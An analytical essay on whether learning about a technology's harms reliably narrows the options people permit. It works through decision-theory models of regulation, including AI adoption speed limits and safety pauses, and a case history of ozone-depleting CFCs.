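# Does learning about a technology's consequences reliably close off risky options?

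## What the claim says and how it can be tested

People usually take up a new technology before they know everything it does. According to Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, many inventions work before anyone understands why, which makes unexpected consequences likely. People learn about those consequences later, through research, accidents or illness, and governments, companies and scientists then have to decide whether to carry on as before. One hopeful view is that as people learn what a powerful technology does, the range of risky things they are willing to do with it only shrinks. This view can be called the ratchet claim, after the toothed wheel that turns one way and locks against turning back.

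The claim has three parts, and it needs all of them:

- *Direction*: learning about a technology's consequences closes more risky options than it opens.
- *Persistence*: options that close stay closed.
- *Generality*: direction and persistence hold across technologies, and not just for a few famous ones.

A country that bans a pesticide after a worrying study but lifts the ban ten years later meets the direction part of the claim but not the persistence part. If every country bans the pesticide permanently, but the same countries loosen their rules on laboratory research as results come in, the claim is true of pesticides but false in general.

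### Feasible and permitted options

An option is feasible if someone knows how to do it and has the means. It is permitted if it is feasible and the relevant decision makers accept it, by law, policy or norm. For example, smoking on an airliner is feasible but not permitted. An option closes when it stops being permitted, and it reopens when decision makers permit it again.

Learning affects both the feasible set and the permitted set. Research into how something works lets people do more things, and they rarely lose a technique once they have it, so the feasible set mostly grows. A ratchet claim would therefore be false of feasible options, so the claim can only concern permitted ones.

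The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", meaning that it can be used for both good and ill. This gives a general reason why the feasible set grows in dangerous directions as well as useful ones. In gene therapy, for example, doctors use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. To make such a virus work, biologists have to learn how to control its spread, its lethal side effects and its ability to evade the immune system. Someone who knows how to reduce these properties can very often increase them too. Nielsen finds the same pattern in quantum mechanics, which underlies nuclear weapons as well as semiconductors and much of molecular biology. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955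 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

Restrictions can limit the use of this knowledge without removing it. Nielsen's example is Evo 2, an AI model of DNA sequences from the Arc Institute, a research organisation. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from the training data, and the model is very bad at producing viruses that infect humans. But they released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that further training on the missing viruses would undo the precaution. Developers of gene therapies have a commercial reason to do this training.

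Nielsen treats the image of a dial that turns both ways as a heuristic, and grants that it doesn't directly fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction that either takes off or does not. He considers it an empirical question about our universe whether deeper understanding brings more good than bad. His argument therefore makes the ratchet claim less comforting without refuting it. Suppose a society permits eight of the ten risky things it can do, and a generation later permits twelve of forty. It has become far more selective, but it also permits more risky things than before. A fair test therefore has to follow a fixed list of options over time and count newly feasible ones separately.

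### The default

What people observe also depends on what is permitted before the evidence is in. Regulators may allow everything that hasn't been shown to be harmful, or only what has been shown to be safe. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on environmental and safety law from about 2016, describes present regulatory culture as permissive, meaning that research, technologies and uses may proceed unless there is a compelling and well-established public interest against them. Drug development is an exception. Clinton Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024) contrasts drug makers, who must test a compound on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on many, with social media platforms, which run small trials only to confirm that a product works before launching it at scale.

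The difference matters a great deal for the direction part of the claim. Suppose chemists study a hundred new compounds and find five of them toxic. A country that allowed the sale of all hundred from the start now bans five, while a country that waited for the results now licenses ninety-five. Both have learned the same facts and end up with the same compounds on sale, but learning closed options in the first country and opened them in the second. Where everything starts out permitted, learning can only close options, so a long list of closings is weak evidence of growing caution.

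### Why the claim is plausible

The claim is appealing partly because it seems that people who have seen a harm will not easily forget it. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, tested a version of this idea on 1,293 settlements founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries, during which there were seven extreme floods. For each 25-year generation before and after a flood, they measured how high new settlements were above the nearest watercourse. New settlements were higher in the first generation after a flood, but in the second they were back to about the usual pre-flood heights. Fanta and his co-authors conclude that the memory of a flood lasts as long as there are living witnesses.

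The result is less clear than that summary suggests. The move uphill was larger in the comparison area than in the main study region around the river Vltava, and the share of new settlements inside flood zones did not differ significantly before and after floods. The settlers may also have remembered the floods but decided that their need for water outweighed the danger. This hardly matters to the question of whether caution persists, since their caution lapsed while the river stayed just as dangerous, whether or not they had forgotten. A better defence of the ratchet claim is that these villagers had only word of mouth to pass on what they learned. Systematic flood records came mostly in the twentieth century, and modern societies write their lessons into law.

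Liability is one such route. A successful suit for damages typically requires evidence of harm, as Andrews notes, so a company that could sell a dangerous product at little legal risk while nobody knew of the danger faces growing damages once the evidence is public. This gives it a reason to stop without any new rule. But the pressure depends on being able to connect the injury to the product. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well where customers feel the harm immediately and can see its source, as in aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. They do badly where the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution.

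People tend to write rules after something has gone wrong and seldom repeal them. The economists Michael Mandel and Diana Carew, quoted by the Mercatus Center, describe a political system that responds to scandals, discoveries and faulty products by adding new requirements on top of old ones. US federal agencies issue thousands of regulations a year and rarely remove any, even when the old ones address no risk worth reducing, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation*. In *Repealing Rules*, James DeLong wrote in 1983 that regulation had tended to be "a one-way ratchet" for almost fifty years, though he added that the debate was beginning to change.

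Several of these writers want less regulation, but they are not the only ones who find this pattern. In *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (2019), the political scientists Adam, Hurka and colleagues find the same build-up in environmental, social and moral policy across democracies.

However, such studies count policies, and a policy does not necessarily close off an option. A new law can license an activity, fund it or set conditions for it, so the number of rules and the number of permitted options can grow together. Accumulating rules may even weaken the restrictions among them. In *When policies pile up*, Carla Goltings (2026) reports the political scientist Christoph Knill's concern that they overload the state and undermine the policies citizens depend on. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that rules stay on the books, which is narrower than persistence.

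### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known reason to doubt the claim comes from the British historian of science David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society could control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the effects are plain, control has become expensive and slow. Collingridge accepted the ratchet claim's premise that knowledge grows, but he thought it comes when acting on it has become hard. If he is right, the direction part of the claim fails because people leave open the options they have learned to regret, even though they open no new ones.

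Collingridge argued that a technology becomes hard to control partly because factories, jobs and habits form around it, which he called entrenchment. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also named other obstacles that later writers neglect. Competitors race to perfect the existing design instead of exploring alternatives. Experts whose work depends on the technology shield it from criticism. Large, capital-intensive systems with long lead times are slow to change course even when everyone agrees that they should.

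Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) also stresses. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and are cheap to correct, and keeping several alternatives available. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody can know that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because a bad choice then loses less money.

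Parson examined how Collingridge's dilemma has worked out since, mostly in environmental, health and safety policy, and found it real but less severe than its starkest statements suggest. He separates two things that Collingridge's chronology combines: whether people know enough to choose a response, and whether they have the legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out. A new technology can pose familiar dangers. For example, a novel factory process may give off pollutants whose effects chemists understand and regulators already have tools to control. Parson writes that advocates of control often lose the early disputes in such cases but have the advantage in the long run, because the harm becomes more visible as the industry grows and the means of control get cheaper. This is about as close as his account comes to describing a process in which learning reliably closes off risky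 options. He adds that the delay is tolerable only if the environment does not suffer sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

Strong control can also make up for weak knowledge. Nobody can calculate every way a nuclear power station might fail. But there are few stations, competent organisations run them, and almost everyone accepts the need for strict safeguards, so engineers build in several layers of protection. Parson thinks something similar applies to dangerous scientific research, where public funders can halt work and the researchers know one another. He acknowledges that some of this success may have been luck.

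Control is difficult when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already in large-scale use, as happened with smog from car exhausts. Sincere scientific doubt about the mechanism then mixes with the industry's self-interest. Parson expects this to predict delay better than the novelty of a technology does. Control is also difficult when the danger depends on how people respond to a capability, as with smartphones and driving, or when a single name covers a loose collection of techniques, as he thinks is the case with synthetic biology and AI.

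Parson also cites the ecologists Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters, who explain the same tension differently. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a fishery can sustain, and political pressure pushes officials to resolve the doubt in favour of a larger catch. In their account, people with both information and authority can still lean towards risk, because the information can be read optimistically.

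Recent writing on AI policy restates the dilemma with little change. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, describes acting early as easy but uncertain, and acting later as better informed but harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" and adds that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Restrictions can therefore become entrenched, just as technologies can. A ratchet requires restrictions to become more strongly entrenched than the technologies they restrict.

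A ratchet, in which closed options stay closed, may not be desirable. Parson recommends acting earlier and, where the stakes are high, controlling more than the evidence strictly requires. He argues that regulators must be able to loosen such controls as well as tighten them, because the controls rest on limited knowledge. A system that followed this advice would sometimes close options and later reopen them, as intended. Restrictions that don't last are therefore evidence against the ratchet claim, but not evidence of bad policy.

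### What would count for and against it

To support the direction part of the claim, a case needs a dated finding, an option that decision makers permitted before the finding and stopped permitting afterwards, and some sign that the finding influenced their decision. A case counts against it if new knowledge led decision makers to relax a restriction, or if they knew of a danger for a long time and changed nothing. A decision maker who forbids an activity above some threshold of estimated danger will permit it again when the estimate falls, so reassuring results have to count as learning too. If only alarming results counted, the claim would be nearly true by definition.

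For persistence the test is time, and the Czech floods suggest looking well past the first generation. It also matters how an option closed:

- A legislature or regulator can forbid it by law, and can later repeal the law.
- States can give it up by treaty, which binds only those that join and remain.
- A profession or industry can come to regard it as unacceptable, a norm that may hold without any legal force but is exposed to whoever decides to ignore it.
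- A substitute can do the same job, after which few people have much reason to defend the old method.
- Sponsors and users can lose interest and stop supporting it, in which case it may come back as soon as the interest does.

The last two can happen because of price or fashion, without any new knowledge of harm. Such cases don't support the ratchet claim, even if the option never returns. An option may also close in one country and stay open in another, so anyone describing a closing has to say whose permission ended.

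One clear counterexample would disprove the claim that learning always narrows risky options. Showing that it usually does so requires a representative sample, which the larger catalogues of cases try to approach. The eight histories that follow, from ozone-depleting chemicals to AI, were chosen for their different outcomes, which include rules that tightened, rules that relaxed and dangers that people learned to live with. Each can show how learning led to an option being closed off or failed to, but because the cases are not a representative sample, the number that ended in closure does not indicate how often learning has that effect.

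## What decision theory predicts about learning and caution

Learning alone does not reliably close off risky options, even for a regulator who makes no mistakes. Suppose she has a probability that a technology is harmful, revises it correctly whenever evidence arrives, and permits the technology only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. She cannot expect to become more worried than she is now, and the set of technologies she permits can shrink, grow or go back and forth, depending on where she starts.

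### Why nobody can expect to become more worried

Economists call someone who revises probabilities correctly a Bayesian, after Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose the regulator gives an option a 4% chance of being harmful. Scientists have a test that detects 80% of harmful options but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The chance that the test flags this option is 12.8%: 3.2 points from the possibility that it is harmful and 9.6 from the possibility that it is safe. A flag therefore raises the probability of harm to 3.2/12.8, or 25%. A clear result lowers it to about 0.92%. Weighting each result by its likelihood gives

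0.128 × 25% + 0.872 × 0.92% = 4%,

which is what she believed before the test.

The same is true of any evidence. The probability of a result times the probability of harm given that result is the probability that both occur. Adding these products over every possible result gives the original probability of harm. So the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, equals her present belief. If she expected to put the probability of harm at 6% next year, she would already have reason to put it at 6% today.

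Economists' models of learning assume that a person's expected future belief equals their present one. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that face the same danger but expect research of different quality. With better research, later beliefs vary more around the same average. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, define learning as a martingale, a process whose expected future value always equals its present value.

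The changes can still be lopsided. In the example, worry falls a little in 87 cases out of 100 and rises sixfold in the other 13. People can grow less worried about a technology for years and then all become alarmed at once, even if everyone has reasoned well.

The averaging property also applies only to the regulator's own expectations. Someone who already knew that the option was harmful would expect the test to raise the regulator's probability of harm from 4% to about 20% on average, while someone who knew it was safe would expect a fall to 3.3%. This is a problem for testing the ratchet claim on famous cases. If historians mostly write about technologies that turned out badly, anyone who studies those cases will find that worry grew with the evidence, even if it had no upward trend across all technologies.

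All this assumes that the decision-maker reads the evidence correctly. People who treat each successful trial as stronger proof of safety than it is can become steadily less worried, as happened in the space shuttle program. Even someone who reads the evidence perfectly can experience negative learning, in which new technical information moves expert belief away from what later proves to be right. She can't, however, predict that this will happen to her.

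### From beliefs to permissions

On average, learning is not expected to raise or lower the estimated probability of harm, but it can be expected to change how often an option is permitted, because permission depends on whether that probability is below a threshold. Suppose an option brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is harmful. If the probability of harm is p, the expected gain from permitting the option is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when p is below B/(B + L). If B is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 10%.

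If the regulator has 100 options, each with a 4% chance of harm, she permits them all at first because each is below the threshold. After testing each option once, she closes the flagged ones, which now each have a 25% chance of harm. On average she closes 12.8 options, of which only 3.2 are harmful.

Then the scientists run a second, independent test. An option that fails both tests has a 73% chance of harm and stays closed. An option that failed the first and passed the second has a 6.9% chance, which is below the threshold, so she reopens it. Only 3.5 options remain closed. The averages for the 100 options, including a third test, are:

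| Tests completed | Options closed | Safe options among those closed | Harmful options still permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

As the regulator runs more tests, the number of options she closes rises, falls and rises again, eventually settling at 4, the average number that are harmful. The amount of danger she accepts stays the same throughout. Most of her first closings were false alarms, and because the evidence is noisy, she needs time to identify them.

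Given what she knows, she is right to reopen options after the second test, although this leaves more harmful ones in use. It also returns between eight and nine safe options to use, and the expected net gain from all 100 rises from 79.2 to 82.1. The reopening depends on the second test being independent. If that test repeats the errors of the first, it adds no information and the 12.8 closings remain.

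If the same 100 options start with a 20% chance of harm, the regulator permits none of them. One test clears 76, lowering their chance of harm to 5.3%, and she opens them all. A second test then leads her to close about 10 of those again. With the same stakes and test, learning closes 13 options when the initial chance of harm is 4% and opens 76 when it is 20%. Learning can therefore open or close options, depending on whether she permits them by default, and noisy evidence causes reversals from either starting point.

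In this example her beliefs and the stakes determine the default, but in practice the law often sets it. An option with a 20% chance of harm may therefore be on sale just because nobody has tested it.

People also learn how large the benefits and losses are, which changes the threshold. If the benefit of an option turns out to be 4 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 31%, and the regulator will reopen options with a 25% chance of harm even though she considers them no safer. If the possible loss turns out to be 49 instead of 9, the threshold falls to 2%, and she closes every option with a 4% chance of harm before any test. A government may therefore relax a rule because it has learned that the technology is more useful, without having learned anything about its safety.

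### Restraint in expectation of learning

So far we have assumed that the regulator can withdraw her permission whenever the evidence turns bad. If she can't, she has a reason for restraint that does not depend on what the evidence eventually shows.

In a simple two-period example, an option has an 8% chance of being harmful. In each period it brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe or a loss of 9 if it is harmful, and after the first period scientists will find out for certain which it is. If the regulator can withdraw it, permitting it now has an expected value of 0.2 in the first period and 0.92 in the second, since she will keep it only if it is safe. Waiting is worth only the 0.92, so she permits it. If she can't withdraw it, permitting it now is worth 0.2 in each period, or 0.4 in all, so she waits. The probability of harm below which she permits the option now is 10% if she can withdraw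 it and 5.3% if she can't. She holds back on the irreversible option because she expects to learn whether it is safe. If no research results were on the way, she would permit it, because 0.4 is better than nothing.

A planner who ignores the chance of learning more about the value of wild land will be too inclined to develop it now. Arrow and Fisher (1974) found this irreversibility effect in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy in such cases "will generally involve some restriction of the activity".

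Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, explain that the result doesn't require the planner to dislike risk. Keeping an option open has a value of its own when information is coming. They measure this value by comparing a planner who anticipates future learning with one who updates her beliefs as news arrives but always decides as if no more were coming. The case for controlling pollution is stronger if information is worth more to a planner who has controlled it than to one who has not.

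They also extend the argument to harm from failing to act. When nutrients from sewage build up in a lake, algae multiply and trout decline. Cleaning up the inflow later may not bring the trout back, because another species may have taken their place. A planner who treats the sewage now can resume polluting if the lake turns out to have been in no danger, but one who waits cannot undo the damage if it turns out to be permanent.

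This restraint fits the ratchet claim poorly, because the regulator closes the option before she has learned anything, and good news removes her reason for keeping it closed. In the two-period example, she opens the option in 92 cases out of 100 once the results arrive. The irreversibility effect therefore supports early caution, but it mostly predicts rules that relax later. If somebody has already permitted an irreversible option, bad news comes too late for her to close it.

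### Where the case for early restraint weakens

The argument is clearest when today's decision affects the future only by limiting later choices. Many real decisions also change how much harm people have accumulated. Larry Epstein gave a general condition in 1980, which Gollier and colleagues restate. It concerns how much future welfare changes if society consumes slightly more of a suspect product today. If this change is a concave function of beliefs about the danger (a curve that bends downwards), spreading those beliefs more widely lowers its average, so the prospect of better research should reduce consumption now. If the function is convex, that prospect should increase consumption now. The condition is exact, but in many models nobody can tell whether the function is concave or convex without further assumptions.

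Gollier and colleagues model substances whose harm builds up with exposure, such as asbestos or carbon dioxide. People consume c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. The damage is x(δc₁ + c₂), where x is the unknown toxicity and δ is the share of c₁ that remains harmful. People learn something about x from research before they choose c₂.

The prospect of research has two opposing effects. People who will be able to cut back sharply if the news is bad have reason to consume more now, a strategy the paper calls "learn then act". But because they will also consume heavily if the news is good, they face more risk in the second period, as seen from today, which is a reason to reduce their exposure in advance.

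Which effect is larger depends on people's absolute risk aversion and their prudence. If v is the utility people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′, which measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence is −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly they respond to a riskier future by saving more now. Gollier and his co-authors prove that better research justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is larger than twice absolute risk aversion. They call the conditions for early restraint "quite restrictive but plausible".

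In one standard family of preferences, people's aversion to gambles of a given proportion of their wealth is the same at every level of wealth. Oddly, the comparison implies that within this family, the more risk-averse society should respond to the prospect of better research by consuming more today. If γ is the strength of the aversion, the ratio of prudence to absolute risk aversion is 1 + 1/γ, which exceeds 2 only when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.5 the ratio is 3, which calls for less consumption today, and at γ = 2 it is 1.5, which calls for more.

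Adding a strict irreversibility constraint to the model leaves this analysis basically unchanged. Precautions can also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's point that a company that has built pollution controls cannot instantly recover the money if the pollutant proves harmless. In a book chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility when uncertainty is greater "has a weak economic basis" because of these other effects. So even a society that fully expects to learn need not start cautiously.

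### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In all these models, information arrives by itself. How fast a society should adopt a risky technology depends heavily on whether this is true in reality, and economists writing about AI have recently disagreed about it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that learning takes only time. Its model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster at some unknown date. If the disaster comes, each sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some sectors cannot switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, the probability μ that one lies ahead falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if there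 is going to be one.

Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Averaged across all outcomes, the probability after 20 years is still 20%, because there is a 12.6% chance that the disaster strikes within that time and raises the probability to 100%.

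The best policy in this model is to let sectors adopt slowly at first and faster later, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should start more slowly when the technology improves faster because its possible damage grows with its capability, and because its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay loses relatively little.

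Until a disaster happens, learning in this model only expands the set of permitted uses. If a disaster happens, the planner stops every use she can at once, but half of the sectors that had adopted the technology stay exposed. One regulation that Acemoglu and Lensman consider is a temporary ban that keeps the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. The ban can help because private companies ignore part of the harm to others and adopt too early, sometimes starting with the most dangerous uses.

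Good news can accumulate like this only if waiting itself provides information. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that regulators learn about harm only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, full adoption of a harmful technology is certain to reveal the harm, while adoption at half scale has a 50% chance of revealing it.

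If adoption is reversible, the prospect of learning from use makes the regulator more permissive. With the earlier stakes of 1 and 9 and no discounting, the highest chance of harm she will accept rises from 10% to about 18%. An option with a 15% chance of harm has an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period. But using it shows whether it is safe, and she can close it if it isn't, so the expected gain in the second period is 0.85. She permits the option because this gain outweighs the first-period loss.

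If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic decision-maker more cautious and a pessimistic one less cautious. Without that prospect, a decision-maker would fully adopt an option with an 8% chance of harm and reject one with an 11% chance. If she can learn only by using the technology, her best choice is to adopt the 8% option at about 64% of full scale and the 11% option at about 45%.

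Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", which means finding harm without putting the technology on the market, as in drug trials and building tests. He doubts that it works as well when the harm depends on how people respond, since a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. He also notes that developers may have neglected safer designs by the time a harm appears, leaving regulators with few alternatives. In his model, society does close off risky options as the ratchet claim predicts, but this happens after wide use, and only if society can still reverse that use.

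*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In the model, a company chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology. It learns by doing as the scale grows, and by waiting as time passes at the current scale. These sources of information can interact. New evidence may change how the company interprets something it saw at a smaller scale, and a side effect may become visible only after both wide use and enough time.

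The company in this model knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares less about harm to society or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that her best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up by each date, based on what she has learned so far. No tax or subsidy in their framework guarantees society more. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that she would have no reason to abandon later. The proof relies on the company being more willing to take risks than the regulator. The company may stop short of the cap because it has seen something worrying, or because it wants to keep the technology small in case bad news arrives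 later. In either case, society is at least as well off, on average, as it would have been if the company had scaled up to the cap.

The cap is there because good news can mislead. In their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the pattern of learning that would do the most damage under a poorly designed rule, such as a simple tax on research. In that pattern, as long as no disaster happens, the company grows just optimistic enough to continue, although the regulator would stop with the same belief. This pattern is plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme.

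Both papers assume that development is irreversible, and the 2026 model takes this further. Its cap can stay where it is or rise, but it never falls. Learning bad news stops further scaling but cannot undo what the company has already done. The model therefore assumes a ratchet that keeps the technology from being scaled back. This assumption is too strong for a product that a government can recall, but it seems about right for knowledge of how to build something.

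Koh and Sanguanmoo do not endorse every early restriction. In hindsight, they judge that the 2023 open letter's call for a pause in training more powerful AI systems "seems premature", because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

### Learning that makes the technology safer

The averaging property applies to a fact that learning does not alter, such as whether a chemical is toxic. Safety research can reduce a danger as well as reveal it, so a regulator can expect her estimate of the risk to fall. She can also expect it to rise if developers are making the technology more powerful. In an extension of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, waiting allows time to make a harmful technology safe.

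Proposals to slow frontier AI, such as the one Dario Amodei of Anthropic made in September 2026, assume that developers can turn extra time into safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when they should take that time. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which can come from operating the current model or from each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both risks in the same proportion.

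A pause for safety research is worthwhile if the danger it removes later is greater than the danger of standing still. For a short pause, the saving per month is

mA − w,

where m is the rate at which research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead on the planned path, and w is the monthly danger of continuing to run the current model. Early on, w is small and A is large, so pausing pays. Near the end the current model is already dangerous and little of the path remains to protect. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause in this calculation only adds to the danger.

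The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy proposals, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. The period he models runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3% of all later danger. If safety research continues at that rate, a pause stops being worthwhile about 16 months in.

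Gan then compares start dates for a single 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research over to safety. If what it learns early protects all later models, the best time to pause is at the beginning, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15%. The beginning is still best if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models change, the best start is a little after month nine, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Pausing at the start is therefore best unless later research is much more productive and early lessons fade, and even then waiting helps only modestly.

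A ceiling on the monthly rate of catastrophe can change the answer again, because a late pause can't undo an earlier breach. If later research is more productive, knowledge fades, and the ceiling is about 0.15, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both the ceiling and a one-year limit on delay. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting protection. Gan's main scenario uses a stricter ceiling of about 0.05, under which no start date works for this kind of pause.

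These results assume that the company follows the rule and that a fixed limit on delay can represent a rival's progress. They also depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. To promise both a ceiling on danger and a deadline, a regulator must be able to rule out that research achieves very little.

In Gan's model, a pause closes off the next step in capability for a year. The company still builds every model it would otherwise have built, but a year later and with more protection. The purpose of learning here is to make a risky option safe enough to permit, so a restriction that ends on time is a sign that the policy has worked.

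## Ozone-depleting chemicals: rules that tightened as the science improved

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the strongest case for the ratchet claim. Governments allowed them by default for almost fifty years, began restricting them in the 1970s, agreed to end their production, and later restricted several of their replacements.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators in the 1930s, and later in air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays, because they hardly react with anything. Many earlier refrigerators contained ammonia or sulphur dioxide, which could leak and poison a household, so CFCs at first made people safer.

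In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability was also a danger. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over many years they drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. That light splits chlorine atoms from the CFCs, and two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

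The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule and the second frees the chlorine to destroy another. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a less reactive compound. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but American consumers began to boycott aerosol sprays, some companies switched to other propellants, and by 1976 CFC production had fallen sharply. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in almost all aerosols, and a few other countries took similar steps. These first restrictions were based on a theory, and so came earlier than Collingridge's dilemma would lead one to expect. Aerosols were also the easiest use of CFCs to restrict, because hydrocarbons or a simple pump could do the same job in a spray can. CFCs were still used in refrigeration,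 foams and solvents, for which substitutes were harder to find.

### Forecasts that fell before the hole appeared

The US National Academy of Sciences periodically estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions continued at about their current rate. Its central estimates or ranges were:

| Year of report | Forecast loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
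| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The forecasts of ozone loss fell after 1979, mainly because chemists had measured more accurately how fast the relevant gases react, and partly because emissions were lower. Scientists knew that the forecasts would rise again if emissions resumed their growth, but the smaller numbers made it easier for governments to wait for more research. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was considering a cap on all CFC production, and then let the idea lapse. It did so partly because of the lower forecasts, but also because industry opposed new rules, the public had lost interest after the aerosol bans, and the new administration in Washington disliked regulation. At about the same time DuPont, the largest producer, wound down its search for substitutes.

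In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay had been thinning every spring, and that by 1984 about a third of it was missing in October. The loss over Antarctica was already roughly ten times the 2–4% global average that the Academy had projected for the distant future.

The models had left out the process responsible. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally bound up in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that do not attack ozone. The Montreal Protocol's Ozone Secretariat explains that in the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air, in which thin clouds form. The two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into ozone-destroying atoms in spring. Forecasters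 had assumed that reactions on surfaces were too slow to matter, so they generally included only reactions between gases, which they measured more and more precisely.

This was negative learning, because better measurements had moved the experts further from the truth. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer examined the episode in *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008). They argue that scientific learning is most likely to mislead policymakers when researchers combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

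If a regulator's first test is wrong, an independent second test can correct the mistake. But if every test relies on the same incomplete model, more data can make her more confident without making her more accurate. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, because it only divides her confidence among the possibilities she has thought of.

Simulations of climate policy give some idea of how much harm this can do. They add a feedback to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. After the first degree of warming, the feedback begins to amplify further warming, and it eventually raises the effect of doubled carbon dioxide by 40%. The scientists in the simulation don't know about the feedback. Each decade from 2000 to 2040, they use the observed temperature to update their estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually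 cause.

They see more warming than they expected and attribute it to a higher climate sensitivity, so in most runs they become confident in an estimate that is too high. This overestimate doesn't make up for the missing feedback, which grows differently over time, so their forecasts of future warming are still too low. In an example with a true sensitivity of 3°C, the errors in century-ahead forecasts are larger in 2040 than in 2000, and larger again in 2080.

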